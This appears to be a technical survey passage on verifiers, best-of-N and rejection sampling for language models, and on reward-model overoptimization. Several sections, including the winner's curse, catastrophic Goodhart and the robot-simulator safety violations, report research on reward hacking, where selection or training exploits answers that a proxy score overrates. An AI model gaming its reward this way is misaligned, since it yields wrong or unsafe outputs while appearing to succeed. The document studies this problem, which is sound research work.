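Current models follow such instructions poorly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to Chow (1970) and tests it on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by never answering. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.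 Moon also reports that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by never answering.

These tests involved single answers without a verifier, but they suggest that developers should not let the generator decide when to abstain. They can instead set the rule outside the model, with a cap on attempts or a threshold on estimated confidence. However, a rule set using one group of tasks may work poorly on another. When Moon calibrated an external confidence threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at 75% than adding the "I abstain" line. A cap has the same weakness. If only one task in ten were easy in the worked example, the cap of three would lose 0.13 points per task, and the best cap would be zero.

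## Verifiers that give scores: what the ROC curve determines

Reward models and many language-model judges return a score instead of a verdict. A developer can turn scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold and accepting every candidate that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong candidates but also more correct ones, so each threshold has its own true positive rate t and false positive rate f.

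The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for one task and one generator. It plots the true positive rate, T(f), against the false positive rate, f. A threshold low enough to accept everything corresponds to the top-right corner, where both rates are 1. Raising the threshold moves the point down and to the left, towards f = 0. The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for scores unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect ranking.

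Suppose the generator is right one time in ten (p = 0.1) and we have two hypothetical verifiers. Verifier A gives high scores to every correct candidate and to 20% of wrong ones. Verifier B gives high scores to 81.6% of correct candidates but only 1.63% of wrong ones. All other candidates get low scores, and the exact scores within the high-scoring and low-scoring groups are random. A's ROC curve rises from the origin with a slope of 5 until it reaches the top, then runs flat. B's rises with a slope of 50, then gently to the top-right corner. Each curve has an area of 0.9 under it, so the verifiers are equally good by the most common summary measure.

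A verifier's f can change while its ROC curve stays the same, because scores can shift relative to a fixed threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this held for only 9. Resetting the threshold may therefore let a developer undo some of the rise in f that comes with stronger generators. However, the comparison covers only a lenient threshold, and best-of-N depends more on the strict end of the curve as N grows.

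### Rejection sampling at a chosen threshold

At any one threshold the verifier simply accepts or rejects, so the accuracy of rejection sampling is again the precision, and the average number of draws, C, is again one divided by the probability of acceptance. Dorner and colleagues combine the two:

accuracy = C × p × T(f)

Where the curve is flat, a stricter threshold removes only wrong candidates. T(f) stays at 1, and each extra draw adds p, here ten percentage points, to the accuracy. Verifier A improves at this rate until C reaches 3.6. Beyond that point, a stricter threshold removes correct and wrong candidates in equal proportion, so accuracy stays at 36%. Verifier B loses some correct candidates from the start and improves more slowly, but continues until it reaches 85% at about 10.4 draws.

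### Best-of-N uses the whole curve

Best-of-N has no threshold. It fails when a wrong candidate outscores the other N − 1. Take one wrong candidate, and let f be the share of wrong candidates that score above it. Another random candidate scores below it with probability

ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f))

where the first term covers wrong candidates and the second covers correct ones. All N − 1 others score below it with probability ψ(f)^(N−1). For a randomly drawn wrong candidate, f is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the average is an integral over f. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. This gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues prove:

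accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df

With a perfect verifier, T(f) is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With two candidates it reduces to

p² + 2p(1 − p) × (area under the curve)

because either both candidates are correct, or exactly one is and it wins with a probability equal to the area. For both A and B this is 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.9, or 17.2%.

| Draws (N, or average C) | A, rejection sampling | A, best-of-N | B, rejection sampling | B, best-of-N |
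|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 17.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 22.4% | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 28.8% | 41.9% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 35.7% | 34.4% | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| 20 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| 50 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

### With many candidates, only the highest scores matter

With a thousand candidates, the winner almost always comes from the top few thousandths of all scores. How well the verifier ranks ordinary candidates no longer matters, and accuracy approaches the precision among the very highest scorers. That precision depends on the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0), which is the ratio of the true to the false positive rate as the threshold approaches its strictest setting. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, rejection sampling and best-of-N converge to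 the same limit:

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

This is the same formula as the ceiling for an accept-or-reject verifier, with T′(0) in place of t/f. A slope of 5 gives a ceiling of 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, and a slope of 50 gives 5/5.9, or about 85%. If the curve starts above the origin, some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, and the ceiling is 100%.

Many judges give only a few scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Iyengar proves that with such a judge, and with ties broken at random, the accuracy of best-of-N converges to the precision of the highest score any candidate can get, meaning the fraction of candidates with that score that are correct. At large N, a judge that often gives 10s therefore behaves like a verifier that accepts candidates scored 10 and rejects the rest.

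Top scores are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak judges and reward models. Choosing the candidate with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On the GPQA science questions, the same rule reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

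### Why rejection sampling wins at equal compute

In the table, rejection sampling does better than best-of-N until both reach the limit. With verifier B and ten candidates, 36% of batches contain no high scorer, so best-of-N must return a low-scoring candidate, which is right only 2% of the time. In other batches the first candidate has a high score, and the remaining nine draws add nothing. Rejection sampling stops once it draws a high scorer and uses the draws it saves to continue when the first ten candidates all score low.

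Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. In best-of-N, the threshold for each candidate is in effect the highest score among the other N − 1. This threshold rejects an average share (N − 1)/N of candidates, as does the fixed threshold at which rejection sampling needs N draws on average. But the best-of-N threshold varies from batch to batch, and on a concave curve a varying threshold lets through at least as many wrong candidates as a fixed one that rejects the same average share.

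Best-of-N still has practical advantages over rejection sampling. The developer knows in advance how much compute it will use and can generate all N candidates at once. In rejection sampling, the developer controls compute only indirectly, through the threshold, and the draws are harder to run in parallel.

### Small tests cannot predict the limit

Under best-of-N, verifiers A and B are tied at two candidates and 1.3 percentage points apart at three, but their limits differ by 49 points. Results from a few draws are even more misleading under rejection sampling, where A is ahead at two and three draws.

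Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a developer has measured best-of-N accuracy up to some N, and the verifier's true limit is below 100%. Two other verifiers would have produced nearly the same measurements, one with a limit of zero and the other with a limit of 100%. The proof changes the ROC curve only for a tiny share δ of wrong candidates at the top of the ranking. If p is the probability that a candidate is correct, the chance that N draws include one of these wrong candidates is at most N(1 − p)δ. With p = 0.1 and δ = 1/9,000, they can lower best-of-100 accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if they outscore every correct candidate, accuracy falls toward zero as N grows.

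For rejection sampling, even if we know the exact accuracy at every level of compute up to a budget, accuracy beyond that budget could still go to either extreme. Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out a fall in accuracy but little else. If accuracy is still rising at the budget limit, it could level off almost immediately or continue to 100%.

These results concern extrapolation from success rates alone. A developer can measure the relevant part of the curve directly by labeling the highest-scoring candidates as correct or wrong. Finding enough of these candidates takes many draws, and certifying the result takes further statistical work, described below under selection rules.

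For a simulated accept-or-reject verifier, Iyengar's method used 32 labelled samples per task to predict success at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early success rates. The power law did better for top-score selection on SWE-bench Verified. From two to six attempts per issue, Iyengar's method predicted success at up to 16 attempts with an error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the power law. An accept-or-reject verifier's two error rates are much easier to estimate from a small sample than the upper end of a score distribution, which top-score selection depends on. The power law's accuracy at up to 16 attempts is no evidence that it would work at a thousand.

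### When best-of-N gets worse

Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a task where every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy cannot fall as N grows if the ROC curve is concave. The slope at each point on the curve is the rate at which correct candidates receive the corresponding score, divided by the rate at which wrong candidates do. On a concave curve, a higher score is therefore at least as strong a sign of correctness as a lower one. Accuracy can fall only if candidates in some range of scores are less likely to be correct than candidates in a lower range.

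Such a range can be very small. Suppose p = 0.1 and a verifier ranks every candidate perfectly, except that one in every 9,000 wrong candidates scores higher than any correct one. The area under its ROC curve is 0.9999. Best-of-N is right 65% of the time with 10 candidates and 99% with 100, but only 90% with 1,000 and 37% with 10,000, and its accuracy approaches zero as N grows. An accept-or-reject verifier with the same rare error would have a ceiling of 99.9%.

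Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best score among correct candidates and the best among wrong ones. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a correct candidate outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, only the upper tails of the two distributions count. If both are normal distributions, correct candidates can have the higher average score and still lose at large N, because wrong candidates' scores vary more. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls towards zero. With means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong candidates, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

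N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means are one unit apart and σ_c is 1, N* is about 3,000 for σ_w = 1.25 and about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2. The formula gives only a leading-order estimate of the peak's location, but it shows that a small difference in spread, which would be hard to measure with a small test, can change N* by a factor of 90.

If correct candidates' scores vary more than wrong ones', accuracy in this model rises toward 100%, but more slowly than coverage does. Yano and colleagues find that the remaining error shrinks roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect verifier it shrinks exponentially. Real scores are rarely exactly normal, and a score with a fixed maximum has no unlimited tail, so these results show only what can happen. In practice, accuracy does decline with trained reward models, which the next section covers.

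### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers. The verifier reasoned about each answer and then graded it from 0 to 10. In most runs, they averaged five grades per answer to get a finer score.

The researchers drew and scored 1,000 answers for each of a small set of GSM8K questions, then used those answers to estimate the ROC curve and simulate both selection methods. Predicted and simulated accuracy agreed closely, and the most visible mismatch was below one percentage point. This agreement supports the formulas, but because the curve and the test used the same answers, it does not show that a developer could estimate the curve from a few samples.

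On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every verifier up to N = 3 and then diverged. On another, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, rejection sampling consistently beat best-of-N with the same compute, even with a verifier whose ROC curve was not fully concave. Rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even when it accepted only perfect scores, so its accuracy levelled off early.

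They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B generating and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B verifying. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 draws, and a problem counted as wrong if none had passed. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at low budgets and differed noticeably only at larger ones.

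### Training against the same verifier

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if its score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The optimal trained model multiplies the original probability of every accepted answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. As β approaches zero, the probability of a rejected answer also goes to zero. Accepted answers keep their relative proportions, whether correct or wrong, because they are all multiplied by the same factor. Dorner and colleagues prove that the distribution in this limit is exactly the one that rejection sampling produces.

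For a generator with p = 0.1 and a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the optimal model is right 21% of the time at β = 1, 64% at β = 0.2, and 67% as β approaches 0. Dorner and colleagues suggest that the ROC curve's slope at the origin may therefore also limit what training against a fixed verifier can achieve.

The absence of a ceiling in *Rate or Fate?* seems to contradict this, but it depends on t staying above f. If the verifier always gives the same answer the same score, the gap between t and f closes as training proceeds. Once the model no longer produces answers that the verifier rejects, every answer passes, so t and f are both 1 and the reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise in reinforcement learning, draws a similar distinction between random errors, which mostly delay learning,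 and false positives that the model can find and reproduce, which lead to plateaus or collapse. It describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution on a single task, and real training may not reach that solution. With no penalty, every mixture of accepted answers earns the same reward, including one made up entirely of wrong answers.

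### Limiting how far selection moves from the generator

Rejection sampling can change the distribution of answers a great deal. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study what selection can achieve when that change is limited. They take the ratio of each answer's probability after selection to its probability under the generator, and require the average of this ratio over returned answers to be at most b. They call this a coverage constraint, though "coverage" here does not mean pass@N.

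A bound of 1 allows no change. Returning only correct answers multiplies the probability of each by 1/p, so with p = 0.1 it requires b = 10. Below that, even a perfect verifier can reach an accuracy of only

p + √(p(1 − p)(b − 1))

which is 40% for b = 2 and 70% for b = 5.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is the share of answers that must change, and it equals the gain in accuracy that a perfect verifier would achieve under the bound. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that an imperfect verifier falls short of the best permitted accuracy by

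cost × (1 − αJ)

where J is t − f, known as Youden's index, and α depends on p, on b and on the share of candidates the verifier accepts.

The shortfall has three regimes as b increases. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, it first grows to 19 percentage points at b = 7.4, where accuracy reaches its 67% ceiling. Between 7.4 and 10, the best permitted accuracy keeps rising but the achieved accuracy doesn't, so the shortfall grows to 33 points. Beyond 10, it stays at 33 points. A stricter verifier, one that accepts fewer candidates than are correct, can reduce the shortfall in the middle regime.

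Ordinary rejection sampling violates a tight bound because it returns only accepted candidates. Mukherjee and colleagues' version sometimes returns a rejected one, which keeps it within the bound and saves compute. At b = 2 in the example, it needs an average of 3.5 draws instead of 7.4, and its accuracy is 32%. They conclude that such methods suit tight bounds and that best-of-N works well under loose ones.

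The shortfall followed the predicted shape in experiments averaged over 5,000 runs, with generators including Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B. The method requires as input the share of candidates the verifier accepts. This share is usually unknown in advance, and the results changed when Mukherjee and colleagues supplied a wrong value.

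## Learned reward models: why quality rises and then falls

A reward model learns from examples, often pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and it is most reliable on answers like those examples. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, which becomes less typical as N grows. In many experiments, the proxy reward (the score used for selection) kept rising with N, while the true reward (the quality that score is meant to measure) rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

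### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-N. A candidate can win because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the more candidates there are, the more the reward model can be expected to overrate the winner.

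Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both quality and error follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.2, of which 1.1 is quality and 1.1 is error. With 1,000 candidates, the average rises to 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The winner's curse makes the score misleading in this example, but more candidates still help because quality roughly doubles along with the error.

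When a verifier only accepts or rejects, the success curve flattens but does not fall, because all accepted candidates count as equal and drawing more of them does not favor those with larger errors. A learned reward model gives scores, so a new candidate replaces the current best if it scores higher. The winning score therefore keeps rising as more candidates are drawn, and quality falls if the highest scores are less reliable than those just below them.

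### An early decline on grade-school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported such a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter generator and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, on those marks to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On the test problems, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall.

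They attributed the decline to larger searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, a risk that outweighs the benefit of searching further. They used 100 solutions in most of their experiments, which gave most of the improvement with a modest amount of computation.

Two other observations fit this explanation. Some solutions in the training data reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the verifier learned from some false positives. A small verifier also worked well with a much larger generator, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly. Such heuristics can sort ordinary solutions well but fail on the unusual ones that a long search finds.

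### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality over thousands of candidates would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Best-of-N then selected answers by proxy score, and the gold model scored them.

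They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N, it follows from N alone. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N returns that answer N·u^(N−1) times as often as the generator produces it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned answers. The average of log u among winners is −1/N, so

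divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where the average unselected answer scores zero and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

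The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows only logarithmically with N, the score can fall much more slowly than it rises. If it peaks at 10 candidates, it returns to zero at about 740. If it peaks at 100, it returns to zero at about 5 million. When the peak comes late, a developer who samples two or three times too many candidates therefore loses little.

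Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also led to overoptimization, but it moved the model much further from its starting point for the same rise in proxy score.

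### Why random noise is not enough

Gao and colleagues show that random noise alone cannot produce the fall. If quality and error are independent and normal, a candidate's expected quality rises in a straight line with its score, with slope

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, as in the earlier example, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each additional point of proxy score. This slope can be small but never negative, so the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score.

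They attribute most of the fall to proxies scoring answers unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Selection then favors ever longer answers, even past the point where length improves them. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers both this effect and the effect of noise. Noise makes the proxy overstate the improvement, while a learned rule that fails outside its usual range makes quality fall as selection continues.

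The gold model is itself a trained reward model, so it may share blind spots with its proxies. Where it does, the experiment would not detect harm that people would see.

### How much preference data a search can use

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given number of comparisons, M, can support. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that with a divergence of at most K, the gain over the generator cannot exceed

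σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data limit the gain because a response that appears in no comparison can only be assumed to be of average quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even optimal use of the data can only find the best relevant response among those.

To test how the gain grows, they labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted dependence on the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted significantly better than linear or square-root growth in M. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the bound by only about 25%.

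Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The recommendation does not give a specific N, because p is a simplified quantity that developers cannot readily measure.

### One loss that shrinks and one that grows

A different approach starts from the reward model's average error, however it arose. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N with a target: any better way of answering the same prompt, such as always answering correctly. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the generator's ordinary answers, and R the largest possible reward. Let C be the average, over the target's answers, of how many times more often the target gives an answer than the generator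 does. For the target that rejection sampling with a perfect verifier would reach, C is 1/p, where p is again single-sample accuracy. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough relative to C, the expected loss against the target is at most

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term is the loss from having too few candidates, which shrinks as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term is the loss from relying on the reward model. Best-of-N returns any given answer with at most N times its probability under the generator, so the mean squared error over returned answers is at most N times the ordinary ε². Taking the square root gives a bound on the average error.

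If C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, and we ignore constants and the logarithm, the first term falls from 1 at N = 10 to 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.01 at N = 1,000. The second term rises from 0.03 to 0.1 to 0.32 at the same values of N. The two terms are equal near N = (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 here. A reward model with a tenth of the error would raise this balance point only to about 460 candidates.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, because a growing upper bound does not show that the loss grows. For any sufficiently small ε and any N above a small constant, there are tasks on which best-of-N loses at least √(N × ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. For example, suppose the reward model is accurate except that it overrates a fraction 1/N of answers by an amount Δ, enough to make any of them win. A batch of N answers contains at least one of these 63% of the time, and best-of-N then loses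 about Δ by returning it. Since ε² is Δ²/N, this loss is about √(N × ε²).

They also prove that for any N, there are tasks on which best-of-N loses at least about ε^(2/3), or 0.05 for ε = 0.01. A different selection rule, covered in the next section, can reduce the loss to the order of ε. The gap between the two rules largely disappears when every answer is either right or wrong. The first term then shrinks exponentially, much as the coverage formula predicts, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible result.

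### The verdict depends on how error and performance are measured

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes the conclusion that best-of-N is inferior even with the right N. One objection is that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the winner. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons, so it may be unclear what the "true" numerical reward is.

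They measure a reward model's error as the probability, η, that it disagrees with the true ranking of two ordinary answers, counting a tie in only one ranking as half a disagreement. They measure performance by win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better than an ordinary answer from the generator. Up to a constant, the loss in win rate is then at most

N × η × log(1/η) + (the share of the target's answers that best-of-N still cannot reach)

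The second part falls as N grows. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other selection rule can guarantee a much better result, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are compatible because one measures average reward and the other measures win rate. The cases where best-of-N does badly on average reward involve rare answers with very high rewards. Missing those answers greatly lowers the average reward but hardly changes the win rate, since a narrow win counts as much as a large one. For right-or-wrong tasks, such as most mathematics and code benchmarks, the two measures agree up to a constant factor. They therefore differ on tasks such as conversation and creative writing, where a developer has to decide whether a rare, excellent answer is worth more than a slightly better one.

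Neither measure removes overoptimization. Under win rate, the first part of the bound grows in proportion to N. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing beyond about 145 candidates when the reward model misranks one pair in a thousand, and nothing beyond four when it misranks one pair in ten. Good pairwise accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does little to guarantee good results from a large search, although actual performance can be much better than the bound.

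### How often the curve can turn

These bounds limit the size of the loss but don't determine the shape of the curve. Khalaf and colleagues study the shape by plotting the average true reward of answers against their percentile u on the proxy's scale. Best-of-N gives each percentile the weight N·u^(N−1), so higher percentiles count for more as N grows. They conclude that the expected true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, and they name four possible shapes.

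| Shape as selection gets stronger | True reward near the lowest proxy scores | True reward near the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises with score | rises with score |
| Reward hacking: up, then down | rises with score | falls with score |
| "Reward grokking": down, then up | falls with score | rises with score |
| Immediate decline | falls with score | falls with score |

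For a task with right-or-wrong answers, a concave ROC curve guarantees the first shape. The conditions in the table allow N to vary continuously and drop below one, so a turning point may lie outside the usable range. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but a single turning point is guaranteed only if true reward, plotted against proxy percentile, turns at most once. Suppose the top-scoring 0.01% of answers are good, the rest of the top 1% are bad, the rest of the top half are good, and the bottom half are bad. Best-of-N returns a good answer 92% of the time with 5 candidates, 6% with 500 and 63% with 10,000. Accuracy rises, falls and rises again as N grows, so a developer who sees it fall cannot rule out a later recovery or assume that a recovery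 will last.

The researchers trained small proxy reward models on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs where a quarter of the training labels were noisy, true reward rose and then fell. In a separate simulation, proxy and true reward agreed except among the top 5% of answers, where the order was reversed. With about 50 or more candidates in that simulation, ordinary best-of-N had about 10% lower expected reward than a rule that chose less aggressively.

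### Heavy-tailed errors

The noise argument above depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are moderately large.

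One analysis treats a score as true quality plus an independent error, and examines the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, average quality also grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality falls back to that of an unselected candidate, an outcome called "catastrophic Goodhart". In this second case, almost every candidate above a very high threshold is there because of its error, so its score carries no information about its quality.

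Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error is also normal with standard deviation 1, the top one in 1,000 candidates by score have an average quality of 2.4, and the top one in 27,000 have an average of 3.0. If the error instead exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³, average quality is only about 0.3 for the top one in 1,000 and falls to 0.1 for the top one in 27,000, even though their scores are higher.

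Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random sequences with the smaller model and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 with Starling, and both sets of scores were close to normally distributed. A search for sequences with unusually high Starling scores found only small gains. The researchers take this as evidence that errors in current reward models have light tails, though they warn that future reward models could differ.

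Quality can decline even when tails are light, because the reassuring result also requires error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be false in practice. In the normal-distribution model of Yano and colleagues, scores have light tails, but accuracy can still fall towards zero because the errors depend on whether an answer is correct. Real reward models can behave the same way. In recent tests on mathematics, the clearest declines came from an OpenAssistant model of the same size as the one tested for heavy tails.

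### Recent results on mathematics and reasoning

Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers per problem from several small open models and used four reward models to choose among them. On GSM8K, best-of-N with the OpenAssistant reward model (OASST) raised accuracy and then lowered it as N grew, while the scores OASST gave the chosen answers kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from a single answer to best-of-8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The MMLU results cover only the mathematics and chemistry questions from that multiple-choice exam set.

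| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only the GSM8K loss is clearly larger than the margin of error, which is about one point on GSM8K and five and a half on MMLU. With the better reward models, choosing among thousands of candidates still gave much higher accuracy than a single answer. The figures do not show whether a smaller N would have done even better. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three tasks, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model holds up when used to choose among many candidates.

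*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found steeper declines over a smaller range. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and the reward model OASST selected from up to 512 of them. Accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 candidates on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

The MATH-500 accuracies are surprisingly low. In another study, a smaller model from the same family solved about 27% of those problems in a single try, so the prompts or the method of matching answers probably differed. The declines are therefore better evidence than the absolute levels. Two newer reward models of similar size, from the Skywork series, performed worse than OASST on GSM8K and showed the same rise and fall, so the problem is not limited to one old reward model.

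### Safety violations in a robot simulator

Best-of-N can also choose a robot's movements. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one, and a scoring rule weighted safety and task progress equally. The simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated.

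The verifier here is a simulator instead of a trained reward model, so the researchers could control its errors. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to predicted object positions, or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They then scored the chosen actions again in the unmodified simulator to get a "clean" reward to compare with the proxy. They ran 60 task cases ten times each, and in some of them the robot had to avoid obstacles or simulated human hands.

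Averaged over all cases and all three kinds of error, going from one candidate to 75 still helped a little. The share of episodes that finished the task without a violation rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free verifier. Violations fell from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the error-free verifier. The imperfect verifier delivered about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

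Results on some tasks got worse with more candidates. When the predicted arm responded too strongly, going from 30 candidates to 75 on the hardest tasks involving human safety lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to place a banana and the predicted arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although the robot finished the task every time. Khattar and colleagues selected these examples because they showed strong effects, and the samples are small, with 50 episodes per setting in the first example and 10 in the second, so chance could account for much of either change.

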